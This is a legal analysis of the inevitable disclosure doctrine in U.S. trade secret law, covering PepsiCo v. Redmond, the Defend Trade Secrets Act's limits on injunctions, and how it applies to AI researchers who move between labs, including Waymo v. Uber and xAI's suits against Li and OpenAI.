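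A Delaware case from about the same time came closer to the modern doctrine. Donald Hirsch, a chemical engineer, had helped design a du Pont plant for making a paint pigment, and American Potash hired him while it was building a competing plant. Du Pont said it had spent $15 million developing the process. American Potash said it wanted his experience, not du Pont's specific know-how. An AI laboratory would say almost exactly the same about a new hire. In 1964 the judge let du Pont's case continue, finding the threat of disclosure "implicit in the situation itself", as Dogan and Slater recount. A temporary order keeping Hirsch out of the job stayed in force, although he had no noncompete, and the judge put off deciding whether a permanent order would be proper.

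### PepsiCo v. Redmond

The doctrine became famous through *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995), a Seventh Circuit decision. William Redmond ran PepsiCo's California business, which brought in more than $500 million a year. He had signed a confidentiality agreement but no noncompete. In November 1994 he accepted a job managing field operations for Gatorade, Quaker Oats's sports drink. PepsiCo's sports drink, All Sport, was far behind Gatorade.

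Redmond knew PepsiCo's three-year strategic plan and its 1995 operating plan. He knew how it would set prices, where it planned to spend extra money against competing brands, and how the new delivery system it was testing in California worked. PepsiCo worried more that Quaker would anticipate its moves than that it would copy its methods. The court compared PepsiCo to a coach whose player had left, "playbook in hand", to join the other team before a big game.

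PepsiCo sued on November 16 and got a temporary restraining order the same day. Two days later the trial judge dissolved it without a request from either side, concluding that PepsiCo had misunderstood Redmond's new job, had not shown irreparable harm, and had offered little more than speculation that he would reveal any secrets. After a longer hearing, the same judge ruled for PepsiCo on December 15, barring Redmond from starting the job through May 1995 and from ever using or disclosing PepsiCo's secrets. The Seventh Circuit upheld both parts of the order.

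Quaker said that Redmond's new job would mostly be to carry out an existing plan to combine the distribution of Gatorade and Snapple, another of its drinks. But in November that plan consisted of one distributor's agreement and a two-page summary of terms, and Snapple had more than 300 distributors, so Redmond would have to make many of the decisions himself. The trial judge thought that Redmond would inevitably rely on PepsiCo's plans in making them, unless he had an "uncanny ability to compartmentalize information".

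Redmond had also misled his employer. On the day he accepted Quaker's offer, he told PepsiCo that he had not yet accepted it and described the job as more senior than it was. He told colleagues that he was leaning "60/40" toward leaving. The trial judge decided not to rely on his word, which would have been the only practical check on his use of secrets.

The Seventh Circuit was less sure about this. It wrote that Redmond might only have been trying to improve his bargaining position, and that Quaker might have recruited PepsiCo people because they were good. But it deferred to the judge who had heard the witnesses. The judge had copied most of the ruling from PepsiCo's draft, including its typographical errors. The findings about honesty were the one major addition, so the appeals court was more willing to rely on them.

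The court stated explicitly that taking a similar job at a competitor is not enough to justify an injunction. It followed its 1987 decision in *AMP v. Fleischhacker*, which refused an injunction against an employee who moved to a similar position at another maker of electrical connectors. It also relied on a 1989 decision that rejected a complaint because the employer had alleged only that former employees could misuse its secrets and that it feared they would. PepsiCo had gone further by identifying specific plans for a given year and the decisions at Quaker they would affect.

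The court's reliance on Redmond's dishonesty is hard to reconcile with the idea of inevitability. If nobody could do the new job without using the secrets, an honest employee would use them too. If honesty makes a difference, the case looks more like ordinary threatened misappropriation, which the employer proves through the employee's conduct. Later Illinois judges have mostly moved toward this ordinary approach. According to Dogan and Slater, they usually accept a claim of inevitable disclosure only with evidence that the employee took secrets or breached some other duty. In *Liebert v. Mazur* (2005), for example, the employee had downloaded the equivalent of 40 boxes of documents and destroyed evidence.

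A researcher who resigns openly and takes nothing is therefore in a better position in Illinois than *PepsiCo* alone suggests, though the former employer may still sue. In *Molon v. Nidec*, the plaintiff, a motor manufacturer, avoided dismissal in 2017 by relying partly on inevitable disclosure. About two years of discovery produced no evidence of misappropriation. The judge then dismissed the case and penalized the plaintiff for pursuing it in bad faith, but the defendant had already spent years in litigation.

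### Testing the argument on an AI researcher

The employer argues that the employee knows secrets that still have value, that the new job overlaps with the old one, that the employee can't set the secrets aside, and that money could not make up for the harm. All four premises are plausible for a pretraining researcher who moves to a rival's pretraining team, but some are much stronger than others.

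A current recipe or compute plan easily meets the first premise, but only for a while. PepsiCo's secrets were mainly plans for 1995, and the order ended five months into that year. An AI laboratory should also have to say when its secrets will lose their value. It could point to the planned release of its next model, for example, and explain why the recipe would matter less afterwards. It should also have to show that the researcher knows the recipe. Someone who built tools for testing finished models may know hardly any of it.

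Overlap depends on the researcher's actual work. *The "Inevitable Disclosure" Doctrine and the DTSA* (Gordon, 2023) lists three factors that courts consider: whether the employers compete directly, whether the jobs are nearly identical, and whether the secrets are highly valuable to both companies. Two frontier laboratories easily meet the first. The other two are harder to meet, because a recipe developed for one kind of model may not transfer well to another. *PepsiCo* suggests an argument that avoids this problem, which is that a rival could use a compute plan to time its own releases even if its models were completely different. That argument fits a research director who helps decide release dates much better than it fits an engineer who adjusts learning rates.

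The claim that researchers can't set aside what they know is partly true. A researcher can refuse to write down a former employer's data proportions, but will find it much harder to propose experiments while ignoring the memory of which ones failed there. Such knowledge will influence the work, however honest the researcher is. But the same is true of nearly every experienced researcher in the field. If that influence were enough to establish inevitable disclosure, taking a similar job would be enough too, and the Seventh Circuit held that a similar job alone is not.

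Much therefore depends on how strictly a court reads "inevitable". In *Strata Marketing v. Murphy* (2000), an Illinois appeals court asked whether the employee "could not operate or function" in the new job without the secrets. Most pretraining researchers could, because a frontier laboratory already has its own training recipe. Pennsylvania's test is easier for employers to meet. In *Bimbo Bakeries v. Botticella* (2010), a federal appeals court applying that state's law required only a substantial threat of disclosure. It barred a baking executive who knew the secret recipe for Thomas' English Muffins from joining Hostess until trial. He had hidden his plans for months and downloaded sensitive files on his last day, so the case does not show that a court would block an employee who had done nothing wrong.

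The new employer can also weaken the claim. Illinois judges consider what it has done to prevent misuse, as well as whether the two employers compete and how similar the jobs are. A laboratory could keep the researcher off the next large training run for a few months, tell colleagues not to ask about the old employer's methods, and keep records of how the team chose its settings. Those records would partly address the trial judge's concern in *PepsiCo*, because a court would no longer have to rely on the researcher's word alone, except about the use of failed experiments.

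The premise about money is strong, because a rival that uses a recipe may gain months, and a court would struggle to put a price on them even if the employer could prove the use. *PepsiCo* offers less support for the premise than it might seem to, because the Seventh Circuit never had to decide whether the harm was irreparable. The trial judge had dissolved the first order because PepsiCo had not shown irreparable harm. When the judge later changed course, Redmond and Quaker did not contest that point on appeal.

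Restricting the job also harms the employee in ways that money may not repair. An Ohio federal judge recognized this in *Emery Industries v. Cottier* (1978), but still barred an executive in the ozone business from joining a competitor for a year and required his former company to pay him $3,300 a month during that time. Years earlier, the company had agreed to a nondisclosure agreement instead of a noncompete. Payment seems the least a court should require when it restricts someone who did not promise to stay out of the field.

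Even if all four premises are true, it does not follow that the judge must bar the researcher from the whole job. An order keeping the researcher off pretraining work for four months might be enough, and the employer should have to explain why it would not be.

### The objections from California and New York

*Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), the California decision that rejected the doctrine, involved an employee whose conduct had raised suspicion. Doug Whyte handled sales to The Home Depot for the lock maker Schlage, which made 38% of its sales to that retailer. Schlage's rival Kwikset hired him for a very similar job. Schlage accused him of attending confidential meetings with The Home Depot after accepting Kwikset's offer, and of keeping a copy of an important agreement. FindLaw's *California Court Rejects "Inevitable Disclosure Doctrine" But Acknowledges Availability of Injunctive Relief*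 reports that after a court ordered him to return confidential material, he handed over a garbage bag of shredded documents and a plastic bag of destroyed disks.

Whyte denied taking secrets, and the trial judge refused a preliminary injunction. The appeals court said the evidence gave it serious concerns but accepted the judge's implied view of the facts. It then rejected Schlage's alternative argument that disclosure was inevitable. It said the doctrine creates an "after-the-fact covenant not to compete", which changes the terms of employment without the employee's consent. WilmerHale's *Narrowing of Trade Secret Protection under California Law* adds that the court objected to the lack of payment. An employer would get the benefit of a noncompete without bargaining for it, even though California would not enforce a noncompete the employee had signed.

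Tyler Paetkau, the employers' lawyer who wrote the FindLaw article, argued that little had changed. California still allows injunctions against threatened misappropriation, and an employer could prove a threat with much the same evidence, such as similar jobs, fierce competition and dishonesty. His argument had some merit in 2002, since nobody has drawn a precise line between a threat and an inevitability. But Dogan and Slater cite a 2008 decision in which another California appeals court found no threat without evidence that the defendant had misused secrets before or intended to. Under that standard, the San Francisco researcher who remembers a recipe and says nothing about using it would be unlikely to face this kind of injunction.

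In *EarthWeb v. Schlack* (1999), Judge William Pauley raised a different objection. Mark Schlack had managed content for EarthWeb, which ran websites for technology professionals, and had agreed to join a competitor. Pauley found that the noncompete in Schlack's contract did not cover the new job. EarthWeb asked him to block the move anyway because disclosure was inevitable. Pauley refused, warning that the risk of such lawsuits could discourage people from changing jobs. He thought that restrictions of this kind should be negotiated openly. Without evidence of actual misappropriation, he would allow the doctrine only "in the rarest of cases".

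Pauley found a one-year noncompete too long because information about the internet industry aged so quickly. That is also a reason to refuse a year-long order based on inevitable disclosure. It counts less against a three-month order, because most of a training recipe's remaining value may lie in those three months. A judge who took the pace of AI research seriously might well issue a short order quickly and refuse a long one.

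Later New York decisions have generally kept the doctrine within Pauley's limits. Courts there use it to support a noncompete the employee has signed, or an injunction against someone who has already misappropriated secrets. In *Janus et Cie v. Kahnke* (2013), a federal judge dismissed a complaint that relied on inevitable disclosure and alleged neither.

### The defenders' reply

Halligan, who practices and teaches trade secret law, thinks critics have exaggerated how new the doctrine is. He sees it as a modern name for the old power to prevent threatened misappropriation, and *PepsiCo* as a straightforward use of that power. Judges weigh the interests of both sides and the public, and appeals courts routinely overturn orders that go too far. He argues that an employer can't wait for proof because a trade secret "once lost is lost forever".

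His history supports only part of this. He begins with an English case from 1820 in which, by his account, the court forbade a former employee to use or disclose medicinal formulas. *Goodrich* also left the employee free to take the new job. These cases show that courts have long been willing to protect secrets before anyone uses them, which hardly anyone disputes. They do not show that courts have been blocking jobs for equally long when the employee never agreed to a noncompete.

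The argument about waiting is much stronger, especially for AI. Defenders also have a reasonable answer to the complaint that courts are inventing a promise. They argue that the researcher did promise to keep the recipe secret, so a judge who blocks a job that would make this impossible is enforcing that promise. The Seventh Circuit accepted this reasoning, holding that Redmond would probably breach his confidentiality agreement if he began work at Quaker.

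Someone who signs a nondisclosure agreement would not normally expect it to rule out their next job. In most states, an employer that wants such a restriction can ask for a noncompete. If it does not ask for one, Dogan and Slater argue, it has either been careless or could not get the employee to agree, and neither is a good reason for a judge to supply the restriction later. This seems right for AI laboratories, which have lawyers and plenty of money to offer in exchange for a noncompete. Defenders of the doctrine have a stronger argument when the researcher has lied about the move or taken material, but an ordinary claim of threatened misappropriation already covers most of those cases.

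### Why the counts of states differ

Halligan writes that at least 17 states have adopted the doctrine. Gordon reports the same number from a 2019 survey by a federal court in Oregon. The survey also found that five states had rejected the doctrine (California, Colorado, Louisiana, Maryland and Virginia) and 28 had not decided. Dogan and Slater count only four states that have applied it in its strong form (Illinois, Ohio, Delaware and Pennsylvania) and two that have rejected it outright (California and Maryland).

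Most of the difference arises because the two counts define adoption differently. The Oregon court included any state that seemed to accept the doctrine "in one form or another". Dogan and Slater counted only states where courts had restricted a job solely because of the risk of future misappropriation. New York is therefore among the 17 but not the four. The same is true of Arkansas, Indiana, Iowa, Minnesota and Utah, where the leading cases involved employees who had already misused secrets or shown that they meant to.

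Some lists also treat any judge's mention of inevitability as a decision about the doctrine. Dogan and Slater found that one study in a finance journal counted Florida because of a 1960 case about a written noncompete. The Oregon court's list also includes Florida, but Gordon notes that a federal court in Florida said in 2021 that the state had neither adopted nor rejected the doctrine. Judges sometimes praise the doctrine in passing and then decide the case on other grounds. Federal judges often have to predict what a state's highest court would do, and lists can present their predictions as the state's own law.

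Counts of states that reject the doctrine have the same problem. A Virginia trial court wrote in 1999 that the state did not recognize the doctrine. In 2013 another Virginia trial court thought the state would probably apply it to an employee who had signed a valid noncompete. Both courts could be right if the first meant the strong form of the doctrine and the second meant only that inevitable disclosure can help justify enforcing a noncompete.

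For a researcher with no noncompete who has taken nothing, Dogan and Slater's count is the more useful. Even their count of four states overstates the risk somewhat, since judges there seldom block a job outright. In 2008 an Ohio appeals court noted that neither it nor the state's highest court had ever applied the doctrine without an enforceable noncompete, though it did not rule that out.

Washington is also on the longer list, and its position may soon matter more to AI companies because the state's ban on noncompetes takes effect in June 2027. Employers in Seattle will then have a new reason to argue that disclosure is inevitable, but judges will also have a new reason to reject that argument, since accepting it would restore much of the power the legislature had just taken from employers.

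## When a federal court may restrict a new job

The Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA) limits a laboratory that sues a former researcher in ways that most state trade secret laws do not. Under the act, a judge can intervene before anyone misuses a secret but cannot bar the researcher from taking a new job. Judges disagree about whether an employer can still use the inevitable disclosure argument to get a lesser restriction.

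### What the statute allows

The limits are in 18 U.S.C. § 1836(b)(3)(A)(i). It begins by letting a judge grant an injunction against "actual or threatened misappropriation" on whatever terms the judge considers reasonable.

A court order under the Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA) may not "prevent a person from entering into an employment relationship." This rule has no exception for dishonest employees or especially valuable secrets. If a researcher has copied a model's weights, the judge can order the weights returned and forbid their use, but can't use the DTSA to stop the researcher from joining a rival.

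The judge may still place conditions on the new job, such as keeping the researcher off a particular project. Those conditions must rest on evidence of threatened misappropriation and "not merely on the information the person knows," so a researcher's memory of a training recipe is not enough by itself.

Finally, the order may not conflict with a state law that prohibits restraints on lawful work. California's section 16600 is the obvious example. An employer might argue that the section only voids contracts and that an injunction is not a contract, but Congress clearly had section 16600 in mind. Washington's coming ban on noncompetes will raise the same question. (These limits apply to suits by the owners of trade secrets. The Attorney General can seek injunctions under a separate subsection that does not mention them.)

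### How Congress arrived at the limits

Senators Hatch and Coons introduced the bill in July 2015. Their draft protected a person's right to accept a job only "under conditions that avoid actual or threatened misappropriation." This implied that a judge could block a job if no such conditions existed, and an employer relying on inevitable disclosure would argue that none did. A group of law professors warned that courts could read the draft as endorsing the doctrine, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Maine's *Recommended Decision on Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2022). Sandeen, a law professor, testified to senators that the bill could lead to more litigation and less labor mobility.

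The Senate Judiciary Committee changed the bill's wording on January 28, 2016. Its report, *Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016* (2016), explains that some members, including Dianne Feinstein of California, feared that federal injunctions would override state laws protecting people who change jobs. The committee cited *PepsiCo* and *Whyte* to show that courts disagreed about inevitable disclosure, but did not choose between them.

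Feinstein explained the new limits on April 4, the day the Senate voted, in a statement printed in the Congressional Record with Senator Durbin's *Defend Trade Secrets Bill* (2016). She quoted the rule against blocking a job and added the word "period," treating the rule as absolute. She said any injunction would need "real evidence of a threat to the trade secrets" and named section 16600 as the kind of state law the bill would preserve.

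But she and the committee said that any stronger state remedies would remain available. The committee knew that some courts had barred employees from new jobs because of what they knew, and it wrote that the federal limits should "coexist with" state rules on injunctions. Employees in California were therefore protected from a new federal restraint, but employers in Illinois could still use the state remedy they already had.

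### Three orders a judge might make

Suppose a pretraining researcher leaves a laboratory in Chicago for a rival's pretraining team. The laboratory could ask a judge to block the new job, to keep the researcher off the rival's next training run, or to forbid any use of the laboratory's training recipe.

Under the DTSA, a federal court cannot order a researcher not to take the job. It can order the researcher to stay off the training run if the employer has evidence of threatened misappropriation. It can also order the researcher not to use or disclose the recipe, which leaves the researcher free to do any work at the rival. Even that order requires actual or threatened misappropriation, unless the researcher agrees to it. Agreeing carries a risk even for someone who has no plan to use the recipe, because an accidental breach could then be contempt of court.

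*My Fav Electronics v. Currie*, a 2024 decision by Judge Rebecca Pallmeyer in Chicago, shows how a judge can limit a job without forbidding it. Currie, who had never signed a noncompete, left a company that buys back used Apple devices and joined a competitor, Diamond Assets. Before leaving, she downloaded many files and renamed some to look personal. She returned her laptop unusable, allegedly after dropping it in a bathtub. Chicago IP Litigation's *Taking Customer List Spreadsheet Constituted Likely Trade Secret Misappropriation* (2024) reports that Pallmeyer found strong evidence that Currie had used at least two of the company's spreadsheets in her new job.

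Pallmeyer barred Currie for a year from seeking buyback business from certain customers of her old employer, and ordered her to let experts examine some of her devices. The order fits the statute well, because it let Currie keep the job and do its other work, and was based on what she had done with the files.

The line is harder to draw when the forbidden project is the only work the new employer has for the researcher. A large laboratory could move a pretraining researcher to model testing for four months, but a startup with fifteen employees and one model might have nothing else for that person to do. The statute's literal text allows the order even there, because a researcher whom the startup pays to stay home has still entered an employment relationship. That would amount to garden leave at the new employer's expense, and few startups would hire anyone on those terms. A judge should probably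 ask whether the order leaves the researcher with substantial work that the new employer wants done. The length of the order matters too, since missing a year of a project is a much greater restriction than missing six weeks.

In *IDEXX v. Bilbrough* (2022), IDEXX, which makes veterinary tests, asked a federal court in Maine to keep Graham Bilbrough from working on products at its competitor Antech that competed with the IDEXX products whose secrets he knew. IDEXX did not ask the court to bar him from Antech altogether, but Magistrate Judge John Nivison described the request as stopping him from working there "in the capacity for which he was hired."

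### Whether inevitable disclosure survives under the act

Bilbrough had worked at IDEXX for more than fifteen years and refused to tell his colleagues where he was going. Four days after resigning, he represented Antech on a call about hookworm. IDEXX alleged only that he would inevitably use or disclose its secrets, not that he had already done so. Nivison concluded that the DTSA does not allow such a claim. He reasoned that the inevitable disclosure doctrine lets an employer win without proving an actual or specific threat, so it relies only on what the employee knows. He added that Congress had rewritten the bill after the professors criticized it, which suggested that Congress did not want the doctrine to apply. Chief Judge Jon Levy of the U.S. District Court for the District of Maine reviewed the recommendation afresh and adopted it in the *Order Accepting the Recommended Decision of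 the Magistrate Judge* (2022).

Nivison described the statute imprecisely in one place, writing that an injunction may not keep someone from a job based "merely on" the person's knowledge. The statute prohibits any injunction that keeps someone from a job, whatever the evidence. The difference didn't matter to Bilbrough, but a court that copied the phrasing might think it could block a job if the evidence were better.

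A federal judge in Oregon had rejected the doctrine that January in *Kinship Partners v. Embark Veterinary*, reasoning that relief based on it "restrains employment." The most important recent decision on this side is *Fair Isaac v. Gurobi Optimization* (2025), from Delaware. Fair Isaac sued the new employer of Dr. Bastert, a former employee, because of what he knew. According to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), the judge dismissed the DTSA claim because Fair Isaac had asked only for an injunction, and the act did not allow one based on what he knew. So an employer's federal claim can fail even in a state whose own law is relatively favorable to the doctrine.

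The same judge did not extend this to ordinary claims. In a February order, Andrews (2026) let a case proceed because the plaintiff had plausibly alleged that a competitor was selling products containing the plaintiff's secrets and using those secrets to speed up development. He rejected the defendants' argument that this was an inevitable disclosure theory.

Courts that allow inevitable disclosure claims under the DTSA rely on the statute's word "threatened." Mintz's *An Emerging Split on the Applicability of the Inevitable Disclosure Doctrine* cites *Fres-co v. Hawkins* (2017), in which the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, allowed such a claim. That decision is not binding precedent, which may explain why Fair Isaac's claim failed despite it. In *Packaging Corporation of America v. Croner* (2020), an Illinois federal judge reasoned that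 the DTSA allows injunctions against threatened misappropriation, and that Illinois courts accept inevitability as proof of a threat. Winston & Strawn's *Illinois Court Dismisses Trade Secret Claims* (2020) reports that the judge still refused an injunction because merely possessing secrets and soliciting clients was not misappropriation.

Nivison thought that most courts accepting the doctrine had applied the federal act together with a similar state law, without directly considering the federal act's words about what "the person knows." *Croner* seems open to this criticism because it uses Illinois law to decide what counts as a threat under the federal act.

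Federal courts in Illinois still recognize the inevitable disclosure doctrine. *Sagent v. Farco USA*, decided on May 5, 2026, concerned three people who had left the drug company Sagent and allegedly helped a German manufacturer replace it as the American distributor of a lidocaine jelly. Chicago IP Litigation's *Suspicious Downloads, Personal Email Forwarding, and Lies to Investigators Sufficient to Plead* (2026) reports that one of them, a finance executive named Jensen, had not personally taken any documents. Judge Charles Kocoras found the direct misappropriation claim against Jensen insufficient but let the inevitable disclosure claim proceed against all three. They were likely to hold similar jobs in the same market, had not worked with urology products before, and had done nothing to prevent the use of Sagent's secrets.

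Part of this reasoning would help an experienced AI researcher, because someone who had trained models at two other companies could more easily say that their knowledge came from elsewhere. Kocoras was deciding only whether the case could continue, and he thought it too early to strike the request for an injunction. The decision therefore does not show what order the DTSA would allow against Jensen.

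Gordon takes a middle position, treating inevitable disclosure as a way to prove a threat of misappropriation and the DTSA as a limit on what a judge can order once the employer has proved one. On this view, a judge could accept an inevitable disclosure argument and limit the employee's work without blocking the new job. Gordon also argues that the doctrine relies on more than what the employee knows, because the employer must show that the new job closely resembles the old one.

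That is a possible reading of "merely," but it would leave the restriction with very little effect. Employers hardly ever sue people who know their secrets and take unrelated jobs. If a similar job at a competitor were enough additional evidence, nearly every employer that sued would have it. Feinstein's demand for real evidence of a threat also fits Nivison's reading better. The courts that reject the doctrine seem right when the employer can point only to the employee's knowledge and the similarity of the jobs.

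The dispute matters less when the employee has taken something. Pallmeyer drew on inevitable disclosure in *My Fav*, but the evidence that Currie had used the spreadsheets could have justified a similar order without it. The evidence of taking was less clear in *PCC Airfoils v. Daugherty*. PCC suspected Daugherty, an engineer who had worked there for 26 years, of printing four confidential documents in his last two days. HCAMag's *Sixth Circuit lowers bar for employers chasing engineers over trade secrets* reports that analysts could not confirm that he had printed them. PCC wanted to keep him off projects involving industrial gas turbine airfoils.

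An Ohio federal judge refused PCC a preliminary injunction in September 2025, finding that it had not shown misappropriation or that inevitable disclosure applied, Bloomberg Law reported. On May 19, 2026, the Sixth Circuit held that the judge had wrongly required clear and convincing evidence on every factor for a preliminary injunction, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2026). A lower standard of proof will help employers that have records of suspicious printing more than those that can show only what an employee remembers.

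### Adding a state claim

The DTSA leaves state trade secret laws in force, so an employer can sue under both. A federal court hearing a valid federal claim can usually decide a related state claim too. A Chicago laboratory could therefore ask the court to limit a researcher's projects under the DTSA and, under Illinois law, to bar the researcher from taking the new job at all.

This can fail if the federal claim does not survive. In *IDEXX*, the court declined to decide whether Maine accepts inevitable disclosure, which it considered a question for the state's courts. In *Fair Isaac*, the judge dismissed the state claims without prejudice, so the company could bring them again elsewhere. Starting over in state court might take months. An employer with evidence of copying can reduce this risk by also alleging actual misappropriation. If the employer and the defendants are citizens of different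 states and more than $75,000 is at stake, the employer may not need the DTSA, because a federal court can then hear the state claim by itself.

In California, adding a state claim doesn't help the employer, because the court in *Whyte* rejected inevitable disclosure under the state's own trade secret law. Tishler (2026) writes in *XAI V. OpenAI* that an employer in California must prove actual acquisition, disclosure or use. This is slightly too strict, since the state also allows injunctions against threatened misappropriation. A judge may delay a new job when an employer alleges that a worker took files. xAI obtained such a temporary order against Xuechen Li after alleging that he had copied its material.

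Bringing the claim under a different legal theory is also unlikely to help, because California's trade secret statute displaces many other civil claims based on the same facts. OpenAI's lawyers made this argument against xAI's claims of unfair competition and interference (Munger, Tolles & Olson, 2025).

An employer may do better by persuading a court to apply another state's law. Kolberg, in *The Inevitable Evolution*, compares two cases with DTSA claims. In *Power Integrations v. De Lara* (2020), a federal court in California applied that state's law despite a contract clause choosing Philippine law, and dismissed the employer's trade secret claim. In *General Electric v. Uptake* (2019), a federal court in Illinois applied Illinois law to an employee who lived in California and had never signed a noncompete. The ruling let GE pursue a theory that would have failed under California law,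 though it did not itself block the job. A researcher in San Francisco who works for a Chicago company could likewise be subject to Illinois law if the company sues there.

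## How courts have treated researchers who left AI companies

The federal trial court for northern California has handled the four best-known disputes over engineers who left AI companies. In each one, the former employer alleged that somebody had copied files. None has ended in a jury verdict, so most of what is known comes from allegations and preliminary findings. There is some evidence that such suits are becoming more common. Companies filed 1,552 trade secret cases in federal courts in 2025, about 20% more than the year before, according to Mondaq, which cites the legal data company Lex Machina. That count covers every industry, but Mondaq adds that AI cases have risen sharply.

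### Waymo v. Uber

In December 2015, Anthony Levandowski, a leading engineer in Google's self-driving car project, downloaded more than 14,000 files from a company server. Many concerned lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. He resigned in January 2016 and founded a self-driving truck startup, Otto, which Uber bought that August. Google's project became a separate company, Waymo, in December 2016. Waymo became suspicious after a supplier accidentally copied one of its employees on an email that seemed to show Uber's design for a lidar circuit board, and it sued Uber in February 2017.

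Levandowski was not a defendant, and he refused to testify, invoking his Fifth Amendment right not to incriminate himself. On May 11, 2017, Judge William Alsup granted part of Waymo's request for a preliminary injunction. He found strong evidence that Levandowski had taken the files and that Uber had known or should have known this when it hired him. The evidence that Uber had used the files was weaker. Waymo claimed 121 trade secrets but could trace few of them to Uber's designs, and Alsup thought some were only general engineering principles.

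Alsup ordered Uber to remove Levandowski from any role involving lidar, to keep him from discussing lidar with its staff, suppliers or customers, and to get the files back to Waymo by the end of the month. The order allowed Levandowski to keep working at Uber on other parts of a self-driving car, and Uber could continue its program. He had stepped back from lidar work two weeks earlier. But Uber could not comply fully without his help, and it fired him at the end of May because he would not cooperate.

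Waymo's trial against Uber began in February 2018, and the companies settled on its fifth day. Waymo received a 0.34% stake in Uber, worth about $245 million, and Uber promised not to use Waymo's confidential information in its hardware or software. Uber did not admit to having used any, and the jury never decided whether it had.

Levandowski later pleaded guilty to stealing one trade secret, a document that tracked the progress of Google's project. Alsup sentenced him to 18 months in prison in August 2020, but President Trump pardoned him in January 2021 before he had served any of it.

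### xAI v. Li

Xuechen Li was an engineer at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, where he worked on Grok 4. He specialized in post-training, when developers refine a model after pretraining. In the summer of 2025 he accepted a job at OpenAI.

xAI's *Complaint* (2025), filed on August 28, accused its former researcher Li of taking trade secrets. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) reported the main allegations, including that Li sold about $7 million of his xAI stock and resigned three days later. When xAI confronted him, he allegedly admitted in writing, with a criminal lawyer present, that he had stolen secrets and tried to conceal the theft. In a later suit, xAI alleged that Li had uploaded its source code to a personal cloud account and then moved it to his laptop.

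At a hearing on September 2, Li's lawyer conceded that Judge Rita Lin would issue a temporary restraining order, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025). The lawyer was more worried about a criminal investigation, because Li might incriminate himself by handing over devices or answering questions.

Lin signed the *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) the same day. Li had to surrender his devices and accounts for up to 14 days so that experts could find and remove xAI's information. He also had to list every place where he had kept any of it. He could raise Fifth Amendment objections to these requirements, but Lin thought the restrictions on Li's work did not raise the issue.

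Those severe restrictions barred Li from any role "pertaining to generative AI" at OpenAI or any other competitor until xAI confirmed that all its confidential information in his possession had been deleted. Until then, he also could not communicate about generative AI with those companies' officers, employees, suppliers or customers, which, read literally, included everyone who paid for ChatGPT.

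The wording closely follows Alsup's order about Levandowski, but the effect was much greater. Lidar is only one component of a self-driving car, while nearly all of OpenAI's work is in generative AI. Lin did not forbid Li to accept a job at OpenAI, and Li could in theory have done something else there, but the order kept him from doing the work OpenAI wanted him for.

A restriction this broad is surprising in California, and the written order does not explain how it is consistent with the state's ban on noncompetes or the federal rule against blocking someone from taking a job. Lin gave her reasons aloud at the hearing. She described xAI's motion as seeking to stop breaches of Li's confidentiality agreement, which may be why the order does not mention the DTSA's limits on injunctions. The order is a weak precedent because Li's lawyer accepted that the court would issue some order and Lin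 had only a few days to decide.

The restriction also differed from a noncompete because its length depended on the deletion of files, not on how long Li's knowledge would stay valuable. Once xAI confirmed the deletion, he could have worked on post-training at OpenAI while remembering everything he had learned at xAI, although he still could not lawfully use its secrets. The weakness was that xAI decided when to confirm the deletion, and Lin set it no deadline. The order as a whole was due to expire on October 7, 2025, unless the judge extended it or the parties agreed to extend it.

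OpenAI withdrew its offer, according to Mondaq. Li, like Levandowski, lost a position that the judge had not formally barred him from holding. A company under pressure to ship its next model may not want to keep a job open for someone who can't discuss the work, especially if prosecutors are interested in them.

Li later invoked the Fifth Amendment when asked whether he had shared any of xAI's secrets with OpenAI. As of early December 2026, no published decision appears to have settled whether he misappropriated anything. Lin's order establishes only that xAI had enough evidence for emergency relief.

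### xAI v. OpenAI

In September 2025 xAI sued OpenAI itself, alleging that it had organized an effort to hire away xAI's staff and take its secrets. Eight engineers and executives had left xAI that summer, most or all of them for OpenAI. Apart from those against Li, the most serious accusations concerned Jimmy Fraiture, an engineer who had allegedly copied source code and other internal material to a personal device. Both men had exchanged messages with the same OpenAI recruiter on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, around the time of the alleged copying.

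The accusations against the rest were much weaker. According to Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi’s claims of trade secret theft* (2026), two had kept work chats on their own devices, and one had tried and failed to open an xAI document about data centers after starting at OpenAI. Two others had simply changed jobs, and xAI did not claim they had taken anything.

OpenAI argued in its *Notice of Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025) that access to secrets is not misuse of them. xAI had emphasized a link to a "cloud storage location" that the recruiter sent Li the day before he uploaded the code. OpenAI replied that the link led to ordinary hiring paperwork and that xAI itself did not allege Li had put the code there. According to xAI's own complaint, Fraiture deleted the code while on garden leave from xAI, before he started at OpenAI.

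On February 24, 2026, Lin dismissed the case but allowed xAI to try again. In ruling on the dismissal, she had to assume that xAI's allegations were true, so she did not decide whether anyone had stolen anything. She concluded that xAI had described its former employees' actions but not OpenAI's. The timing of the departures and the encrypted messages did not make it plausible that OpenAI had encouraged a theft. She also worried that a company could otherwise be sued whenever it hired someone who had improperly kept files from an old job, even if nobody at the company used them. However, she wrote that xAI might have valid claims against a couple of the former employees.

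xAI's success against Li hurt it here. An employer can be liable for what employees do as part of their work, but Li never became an OpenAI employee. As Mondaq points out, the order that kept him away also kept xAI from arguing that OpenAI had put the stolen code to use. The article treats this as a lesson about which remedies to seek first. That seems right as far as it goes, but the order probably cost xAI less than the article implies. Fraiture did start at OpenAI, and the claim based on him failed as well because xAI alleged no use of its secrets there. If Li had started too, xAI would still have needed evidence of what he did in the job. It would also have had to let a man it accused of holding its entire source code begin work at its main rival.

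xAI then asked for a six-month pause, hoping to find evidence against OpenAI through other litigation. Lin refused on March 9, on the ground that a company should investigate before it sues, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026).

xAI's next complaint focused on a presentation Li had allegedly given to OpenAI during the hiring process. OpenAI had said in October that this presentation never took place. According to xAI, the slides contained details of its training recipes, which methods had worked best, and what had gone wrong during training. The alleged leak is similar to the case of a pretraining researcher who remembers a recipe, because someone can reveal this information by talking, without handing over a file.

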